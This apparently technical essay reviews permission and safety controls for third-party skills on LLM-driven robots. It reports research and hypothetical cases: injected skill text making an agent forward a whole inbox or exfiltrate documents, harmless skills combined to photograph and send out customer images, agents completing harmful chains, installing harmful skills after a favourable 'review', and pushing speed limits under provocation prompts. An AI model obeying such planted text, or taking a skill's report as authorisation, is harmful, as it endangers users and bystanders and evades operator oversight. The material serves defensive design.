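The earlier version describes tests on 23 skills using Claude Code with a model from Xiaomi. SkillGuard had little effect on ordinary work, as the agent completed 59 of 69 tasks with it and 60 without it. The tests ran unattended and the software approved every request for confirmation, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks.

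The tests also favoured SkillGuard because the researchers generated each manifest from the clean skill, before adding the attack. A malicious publisher would write the manifest too, and could request whatever permissions the attack needed. The tests more closely resemble tampering with an honest skill after approval, which a host could already detect by checking the file hashes.

#### The attacks that still worked

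In one attack that SkillGuard stopped, a document-editing skill told the agent to run a "backup" script. The script would have sent the document to an outside server, which the skill's manifest didn't permit.

In one attack on an email skill, added text told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The attack succeeded because forwarding uses the same permissions as sending ordinary email, which the skill had. AgentBound missed the redirected cryptocurrency payments for the same reason.

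Better attribution wouldn't have stopped the forwarding, because the email skill was responsible for the action and its manifest allowed it. Similarly, a restocking skill could tell the agent to stack bottles at the edge of the shelf, using only the arm and gripper permissions the skill had requested. Attribution can keep a skill within its own permissions, but it can't detect misuse of those permissions.

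### Permissions on tools instead of skills

Another option is to stop giving permissions to skills. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Thea, software that lets a language model control robots by calling tools. They ran it on three types of robot. Thea applies permissions and safety checks to tools, while a skill is only "advice", such as house rules for tidying a desk. Anything that moves the robot has to be a tool.

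The model makes one tool call at a time, and Thea runs checks that the model can't skip. For example, Thea measures the free space around the robot before it drives, blocks navigation if no direction is clear, and shortens a straight movement that would go too far. Thea's developers list force limits and safety around people among the problems they haven't solved.

This design doesn't attribute tool calls to particular skills. If the counting text leads the agent to call the arm tool, the tool applies the same limits as it would for the restocking skill. The operator can't allow one loaded skill to use the arm and forbid another, and the limits have to suit every skill that uses the tool. If restocking cans needs 0.5 metres per second but arranging wine glasses is safe only at 0.1, the operator has to choose between restocking slowly and risking broken glasses, or provide two tools and rely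 on the agent to pick the right one.

On the other hand, a text-only skill no longer needs a manifest, so its publisher can't submit a false or excessive one. The operator can focus on a few tools and set their limits assuming that the agent may read bad advice.

Third-party code still needs a manifest. A developer with a better way of grasping bottles would have to supply it as a tool, and that tool could be malicious. But Thea already runs its larger tools as separate processes. If a host also gave each of these tools its own account and grant, the host could identify which commands came from each tool's code. It still couldn't determine which skill's text had led the model to call the tool.

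If a robot uses both code and text add-ons, it seems sensible to give the code add-ons manifests and the text add-ons no permissions. The job the worker selects could then determine which tools are available.

### Harmless skills that are dangerous together

The restocking skill may use the camera but not the network. Suppose the operator adds a reporting skill that sends stock levels to head office and may use the network but not the camera. Each skill's permissions are reasonable on their own, but an agent with both skills can photograph customers and send the pictures out of the shop.

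The host can look for such combinations during installation. If *F* is a set of permissions that the operator doesn't want together, the host should warn about two skills with grants *G*₁ and *G*₂ when

*F* ⊆ *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂, but *F* ⊄ *G*₁ and *F* ⊄ *G*₂

Here *F* is {camera, network}. The operator could then decide never to load the two skills in the same session.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied a check of this kind to 1,520 skills from ClawHub. It defined ten forbidden combinations, such as both reading files and sending data over the network. The 651 skills that passed individually form 211,575 pairs, and the check flagged 22% of those pairs.

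Most of the warnings were false alarms, partly because the researchers identified permissions by searching for text patterns. From a human review of a sample of 200 warnings, they estimated that 18% were valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%. They project that about 4% of all pairs pose a real risk. Enforced manifests would give the check better data, but many combinations would still be harmless in practice.

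#### Whether the model makes the connection

A dangerous pair of skills does harm only if the agent uses them together. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, using 150 cases in a simulated environment, some of which involved controlling devices. Each case paired a skill that finds a target, such as a device, with a skill that can act on it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent changed something about the target that the first skill had found.

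When the task mentioned no harmful chain, agents with both skills completed one in 33.6% of trials on average. With only one of the skills, the rate was 1.4% or less. That contrast is less striking than it looks, because one skill could hardly meet a test that required both steps. The differences between models are more informative:

| Model | Success with both skills |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |
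| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |

These models are no longer the newest, and their ranking may have changed. Still, the same two skills could be nearly harmless with one model and dangerous with another. GPT-5.5 did far worse than GPT-5.4, so even an upgrade from the same company can increase the risk. An operator should therefore repeat any tests after switching models.

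Wang, Qian and colleagues also found large differences between models when they asked them to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials, so the skills hadn't caused the behaviour. They concluded that the installed skills determine what an agent can do, and the model determines whether the agent acts. An operator can control which actions are possible much more reliably than whether the agent takes them.

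#### Reviews that the agent mistakes for approval

A skill can also contribute to harm without supplying a target or a tool. Xie and colleagues asked five models to install harmful skills. On average, the models installed them 1.1% of the time, but 83.9% of the time when a security-review skill had first produced a favourable report. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate after a favourable report, at 25.2%.

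In a third set of tests, the agents had to approve or reject risky requests, some of them about operational safety. They approved 15.7% of the requests when the surrounding text was unrelated, and 34.0% when they were given an advisory report that sounded favourable but gave no formal authorisation. A robot's operator should therefore keep the approval of new skills and wider permissions outside the agent, so that a skill's report cannot substitute for a decision.

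*Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies how attackers could exploit interactions between individually harmless skills to produce a chosen malicious behaviour. Checking every group of skills quickly becomes impractical, since twenty skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

#### Interactions through the room

Skills can also affect each other indirectly, as in Kafle and colleagues' attack on the Nest camera. This can happen even without a shared record, because one skill can change the room in which another is working.

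In the shop, an energy-saving skill might turn off the lights at 10 p.m. while the restocking skill is placing a jar. The camera image goes dark, the agent misjudges the position of the shelf, and the jar falls. Both skills have stayed within their grants, and the host has attributed every command correctly. To prevent this, the operator needs a rule based on conditions in the room, such as refusing new arm movements when the camera image is too dark, whichever skill turned off the lights.

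## How far permissions can limit physical harm

Even if the first five premises hold, a skill can hurt someone while doing only what its permissions allow (premise 6). A permitted movement that was harmless five minutes ago can break someone's finger if the finger is now in the way.

### The worst outcome within reach

The physical blast radius of a skill is the worst outcome that permitted commands could bring about from the present state. Let *x* be the present state of the robot and its surroundings, and *P* the set of permitted commands. Reach(*x*, *P*) is the set of states that some sequence of those commands could lead to, allowing for whatever people nearby might do in the meantime. If *h*(*y*) is the harm done on reaching state *y*, then

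*B*(*x*, *P*) = max { *h*(*y*) : *y* ∈ Reach(*x*, *P*) }

The operator chooses *P* by approving a grant. Much of *x* changes from minute to minute and isn't in the manifest, such as who is standing in the aisle or whether the floor is carpet or tile.

The restocking skill in the example manifest may lift goods up to 1.6 metres and open its gripper anywhere in its box. If it drops a 1.5-kilogram bottle from that height before opening time, the bottle lands with 1.5 × 9.8 × 1.6 ≈ 24 joules of energy, leaving broken stock and a wet floor. If the skill gives the same command under the same permission while a child one metre tall is standing under the gripper, the bottle falls 0.6 metres and hits the child's head with about 9 joules.

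Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. The damage a program can do with access to a folder depends on what is in the folder, but the operator can check the contents before approving access. A robot's operator can't check in advance who will walk down the aisle, and should therefore judge a grant by the worst conditions likely while the skill is running, which may be much worse than those on the day of installation.

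### How hard the arm can hit

In a collision, speed matters more than mass, because kinetic energy (½*mv*²) rises with the square of the speed. If the moving part of the shop robot's arm has a mass of 8 kilograms, including the load, it has 0.25 joules of kinetic energy at the operator's limit of 0.25 metres per second and 36 times as much at the arm's top speed of 1.5 metres per second.

How badly that energy hurts a person depends on where the arm hits and whether that part of the body can move away. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, treats each part of the body as a mass on a spring. For a hand, it uses a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness *k* of 75,000 newtons per metre. If the hand is free to recoil, the peak force is roughly *v*√(*μk*), where *μ* = (0.6 × 8)/(0.6 + 8) ≈ 0.56 kilograms. If the shelf stops the hand from recoiling, all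 the arm's energy goes into squeezing the hand, and the peak force is roughly *v*√(*mk*).

| Arm speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force on a free hand | Peak force on a trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.25 J | 50 N | 190 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 1 J | 100 N | 390 N |
| 1.5 m/s | 9 J | 310 N | 1,160 N |

The specification limits the force on a hand to 140 newtons for sustained squeezing and 280 newtons for contact lasting less than half a second. These limits are meant to correspond to the onset of pain, so exceeding one doesn't necessarily cause an injury. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm's force is well below the limit for brief contact if it bumps a hand in open space, but well above it if the hand is against the shelf. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, even for brief contact. The same calculation gives about 115 newtons on a face at 0.25 metres per second, so even the operator's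 cautious setting would be too fast for an arm that might hit someone in the face.

These are rough estimates. They overstate the force by assuming that the whole arm moves as fast as the gripper, but understate it for a trapped hand because the motors keep pushing after the impact. An operator would need to measure the real forces.

According to IBF Solutions, which sells software for machine safety, ISO has since moved the specification's content into ISO 10218-2, part of its 2025 standard for industrial robots. That part covers three ways of working near people: guiding the robot by hand, controlling its speed and distance from people, and limiting its power and force. ISO (2025) states in its summary that the standard's first part doesn't apply where the public has access. A shop that uses a robot to restock during opening hours can use the standard's numerical limits, but following the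 standard wouldn't show that the robot is safe around customers.

### Knives and hot drinks

The energy calculation also assumes a blunt arm. An arm holding a kitchen knife still carries 0.25 joules at 0.25 metres per second, but the force acts on a tiny area. ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure, to between 110 and 300 newtons per square centimetre depending on the part of the body. A centimetre of blade with an edge 0.02 millimetres wide has an area of 0.002 square centimetres. Pressing it against skin with 10 newtons, a quarter of the permitted grip force, produces a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

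With a cup of tea, the heat is far more dangerous than the impact. A quarter of a litre of water at 90 °C releases more than 50 kilojoules as it cools to skin temperature, about 200,000 times the arm's kinetic energy. Only part of that heat would reach a person if the tea spilled on them, but it could still scald them. In both cases the arm complies with its limits on speed, position and grip force.

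ISO treats an industrial robot by itself as an incomplete machine, so its approach is to assess the whole application as well as the robot. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the second part of the 2025 standard explicitly covers the gripper or tool, the parts it handles, the intended use and the safeguards. A robot that passes an assessment for stacking cereal boxes may therefore need another before it slices bread.

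Skill stores make it harder to track what a robot handles, since a download can change the load without anyone touching the hardware. A manifest could help by describing the intended load, for example "packaged goods under 2 kilograms, nothing sharp or hot". The host couldn't reliably enforce that description, but if an update changed it, the operator would know that the old risk assessment no longer applies.

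### Small movements that add up

A skill has placed 40 bottles of 1.5 kilograms each on a shelf that can bear 60 kilograms. It places the forty-first bottle with the same movement, speed and force as the others, so a host that checks each command separately allows it, and the shelf may collapse.

To prevent this, the host needs a running total. If *W* is the weight already placed and *w* the weight of the next bottle, the host refuses to let the arm place the bottle when

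*W* + *w* > 60 kg

A force sensor in the robot's wrist can measure *w*. The total will be too high if customers take bottles, which is safe, but too low if a colleague adds bottles by hand, which is unsafe. All the skills on the robot also have to share one total, or two restocking skills could each put 60 kilograms on the same shelf.

Other quantities add up in similar ways. A skill can push a jar towards the edge half a centimetre at a time, or open a valve one degree at a time until a tank overflows. ROSClaw's validator caps the robot's speed but not the distance it travels, so ten permitted commands to drive one metre move it ten metres. Cardenas and colleagues say the validator could also support limits on how often a command runs and zones the robot must stay out of, but they didn't test either.

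Running totals can only detect the kinds of harm that somebody thought to measure. For example, a running total of the weight on a shelf won't show that the robot has been stacking boxes in front of the fire exit.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Software often lets people undo mistakes. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), who also proposed the ECM manifest format, tried to extend this to robots. The paper's framework checks each request, monitors the movement and, if something goes wrong, can order a rollback to an earlier safe state.

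The sample manifest for grasping an object specifies `rollback: release_and_retract`, which shows how hard it is to choose a rollback in advance. Letting go and backing away is sensible if the gripper has closed around a jar that is still standing on the shelf, but it drops the jar if the arm has already lifted it.

In the researchers' simulation, 53.3% of rollbacks succeeded. Some abilities could not be rolled back, while rollbacks of the others succeeded in 88–92% of attempts. The researchers point out that a failed rollback on a physical robot often means the arm can't return to a safe position.

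A check is usually better placed just before the irreversible step, which for the restocking skill is opening the gripper. While the arm holds a 1.5-kilogram bottle in the air, the wrist sensor measures about 15 newtons. Once the bottle is standing on the shelf, the reading falls almost to zero. The host could keep the gripper closed until the reading drops, which would prevent releases in mid-air. A malicious skill could still balance the bottle on the edge of the shelf, so the rule would reduce the possible harm but not eliminate it.

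### Refusals that cause harm

A robot keeps moving, holding or falling after the host has refused a command, so a refusal isn't always safe.

Speed limits can create a danger when the host rejects commands that exceed them. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second when the shop opens and the limit drops to 0.25. The skill sends a command to slow to 0.4, which the host rejects because it is still above the new limit. If the arm's controller keeps to the last accepted speed until it gets another command, the arm continues at 0.5, which is faster than if the host had accepted the command.

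Time limits can be worse. If the restocking skill's ten-minute permission expires just after the gripper pins someone's finger to the shelf, the host will reject the command to back away.

Withdrawing permission while the arm holds a load causes a third problem, and the outcome depends on the gripper. Some motorised grippers stay closed without power, but many suction grippers drop their load soon after the pump stops. An operator who revokes `gripper.use` in an emergency may not know which kind the robot has.

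In terms of *B*(*x*, *P*), removing commands from *P* can't make the worst case worse for a malicious skill, which could already have chosen not to use them, but it can take away the one command an honest skill needed to prevent an accident. Locks and valves have the same problem, since refusing to unlock a door is the wrong default during a fire, and refusing to open a cooling valve may ruin the machine it cools.

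A crash of the checking software has the same effect as refusing every action at once. Qin and colleagues chose to halt all actions if their framework fails, and acknowledge that halting could itself cause failures when timing is critical. Halting still seems right for most robots, provided it is done more carefully than simply cutting the power.

### Safe ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes but leaves the power on. None of them suits every situation:

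| Situation | Stop that makes it worse | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Suction gripper holding a bottle in the air | Cutting all power | Hold still with the power on, then put the bottle down |
| Finger pinned to the shelf | Holding still | Back off slowly |
| Cup of hot tea in the gripper | Braking as hard as possible | Slow down smoothly and keep the cup level |
| Humanoid in mid-step | Cutting all power | Finish the step and crouch |

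The `brake_and_hold` setting in the sample ECM manifest is suitable for the bottle but would keep the finger trapped. A single stopping behaviour is therefore too coarse for the whole skill. The publisher could declare a separate one for each phase of the job, such as reaching, carrying and releasing.

No single party knows enough to choose how the robot should stop. The robot's manufacturer knows how the brakes and gripper behave without power, the publisher knows what the skill is carrying in each phase, and the operator knows whether there is a staircase behind the robot. A sensible division is for the manufacturer to build and test a small set of stops, the publisher to propose one for each phase, and the operator to approve the choices after trying them on site with a real load.

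The manufacturer's controller should carry out the stop, rather than the agent or the skill, which may itself be the reason for stopping. The controller should be able to stop the device and back it away slowly even when the skill's grant allows no movement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It also requires that a machine not drop or throw what it is holding if the power or network connection fails, so a robot whose gripper opens when the Wi-Fi goes down would not comply.

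### Limits that skills and agents cannot change

Limits on speed and force, and the ability to stop, belong in a controller that neither the skill nor the agent can alter. One reason is that a model takes one to three seconds to respond, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 to 4.8 metres in that time. Cardenas and colleagues say that avoiding obstacles and controlling force require a response within a tenth of a second, so dedicated controllers have to do these jobs.

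Tampering is another reason to enforce the speed limit in a separate controller. If the limit is in a settings file on the agent's computer, a skill that can run shell commands may be able to edit the file. A skill's text could also lead the agent to edit it. Neither method works on a separate controller that accepts new limits only from someone at its own locked panel.

Engineers can also test a small controller much more thoroughly than an agent platform. IBF Solutions notes that even very weak robots, which the 2025 standard puts in a class with reduced requirements, usually need controls that meet "performance level b". This ISO 13849-1 level allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation. Most robots must meet a stricter level. Nobody could give a comparable figure for a language model, or for an ordinary computer running third-party skills.

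The safety controller's limit can be useful even if it is looser than the grant. Suppose the operator grants a speed of 0.25 metres per second, which the host enforces, and sets the arm's own safety controller to 0.5. If a bug or an attacker disables the host's check, the arm's energy can rise to 1 joule, but not to the 9 joules it would have at the motors' top speed. The intersection rule then uses the safety controller's setting as the device's limit, instead of the motors' top speed.

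A safety controller can't replace a grant, though, because it usually applies the same limits to every skill. It also can't distinguish a bottle in the middle of a shelf from one on the edge.

### ROSClaw's checks on physical robots

ROSClaw's validator runs outside the model, and Cardenas and colleagues tested it on physical robots. On the wheeled one, a TurtleBot3, the model could send driving commands on /cmd_vel, give the navigation software a destination and read the sensors. The validator refused all service calls and changes to settings. It also refused direct driving commands above 1 metre per second, whether forwards or in reverse.

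The researchers gave four models ten prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", and repeated each one ten times.

| Model | Prompts with at least one refused action | Median overspeed, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.57 |

The overspeed column covers only the prompts that led a model to request too high a speed. In smaller tests on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, models refused between 12% and 54% of prompts. All these models date from early 2026 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

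Stating the limits in the model's prompt helped reduce refusals. When the researchers removed the numerical limits from GPT-5.2's prompt but continued to enforce them, the share of prompts with a refusal rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, hiding the limits raised the share from 14% to 22%. But some models requested forbidden actions even when their prompts included the limits.

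Cardenas and colleagues report that ROSClaw intercepted 100% of the forbidden actions, but they counted an attempt only when the validator blocked something. A harmful action that the validator failed to recognise would not have appeared in the count. The result therefore shows that the check worked as written, but doesn't show that the robot was safe.

ROSClaw's speed limit was also higher than the robot's own top speed, which Robotis, the maker of the TurtleBot3, rates at 0.26 metres per second for the version in these tests. When the model sends a destination instead of a velocity, ROSClaw checks that the model may use the navigation software, which then chooses the speed. Cardenas and colleagues say that avoiding collisions and keeping the robot within a work area need additional layers. They offer an optional check that blocks forward movement when the laser scanner detects something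 within 0.35 metres, but report no results for it.

Some models kept sending the same blocked command, which accounted for 19% of all failures in the ordinary tasks. ROSClaw had no automatic way to break the loop. If a robot is holding a load, the host should switch to a safe stop after a few identical refusals.

### A monitor tested in simulation

A check before each action can't detect a person who walks up afterwards. Qin and colleagues added a monitor that watches the robot while it moves and can pause it. They compared the framework with simpler approaches in 1,000 randomised trials per method and task, using a simulated arm on a mobile base:

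| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during movement | Unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules before each action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Fuller checks before each action | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Fuller checks and a monitor | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

An unauthorised action might enter a forbidden zone or lack a permission. Violations during movement included excessive force and a person coming too close. Unsafe continuation means the robot carried on after a violation. The 96.2% came entirely from the checks beforehand, not from the monitor.

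The 61.3% detection rate is very weak evidence about real robots, because the simulated monitor didn't have to recognise anything. The software decided at random whether each violation was detected, using a probability, called "sensitivity", that the researchers had chosen. They set it to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in four types of environment, an average of 0.6, so the monitor detected about 60% of the violations.

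Qin and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and tried sensitivities from 0 to 1. At the maximum, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations and unsafe continuation fell to zero. They warn that higher sensitivity causes more false alarms. Staff would soon switch off a monitor that kept stopping the robot needlessly. Qin and colleagues don't report how many false alarms occurred, so the results can't help an operator choose a setting.

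The monitor was worst at detecting the most important violations, those in which a person came too close. It caught only 24.8% of these, compared with 73.5% of speed violations. The researchers had programmed it to ignore people unless the sensitivity was above 0.7, which it was only in the environment designed to be shared with humans.

This may also have made the 22.2% figure too low. The monitor missed 38.7% of violations, so one would expect the robot to continue unsafely in about as many cases. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but its test of different sensitivities points to a possible cause. Detections and unsafe continuations add up to 79.6% of violations at every reported setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and above. The difference of 16.8 percentage points almost exactly matches the one-sixth of violations that involved a person coming too close. The study apparently didn't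 count these as unsafe continuation when the monitor was set to ignore people. If so, unsafe continuation actually fell from 100% to nearly 39%.

The study leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

### The EU's rules on corrupted software

The EU's machinery regulation will turn some of these engineering principles into legal duties from 20 January 2027. It covers consumer as well as professional machines, so the shop can't ignore it as it might ignore ISO 10218.

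The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a section on corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software or data. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, stresses that this includes authorised changes. Installing a skill would probably count as an authorised change.

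Signed files and a log of their hashes would be an obvious way to meet part of this duty, though the regulation doesn't require signatures or manifests. Keeping the safety limits in a separate controller should also make compliance easier, because the manufacturer would only have to protect a small amount of critical software instead of every skill in a store.

Another section resembles a manifest more closely. If a machine is designed to operate with some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change those limits in a way that could create a hazard. An operator could therefore shrink the restocking skill's box but not extend it beyond the manufacturer's limits.

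Third-party skills are hard to fit into this scheme because they are meant to add tasks. Under the regulation, a digital change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A skill that teaches a shelf-stacking robot to carry knives might qualify. A manufacturer with its own skill store could argue that it had foreseen such additions, but it would then have to cover them in its risk assessment.

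In January 2026, manufacturers asked to postpone the cybersecurity rules because the supporting technical standards were not expected until late 2026 (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). The proposed new date was 11 December 2027, and European trade unions opposed any delay, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The official consolidated text of 29 May 2026 still gives January 2027 as the start date, and Interempresas repeated that date in November.

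A separate EU law on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the machinery regulation without moving the January date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that further legislation due by 2 August 2028 will add the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines to the machinery regulation. Until then, a manufacturer whose robot uses AI to detect people has the general safety requirements to follow but not the detailed ones.

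Robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale under the old rules. The shop's robot may therefore never have a protected record of its safety software, even if the operator keeps installing new skills.
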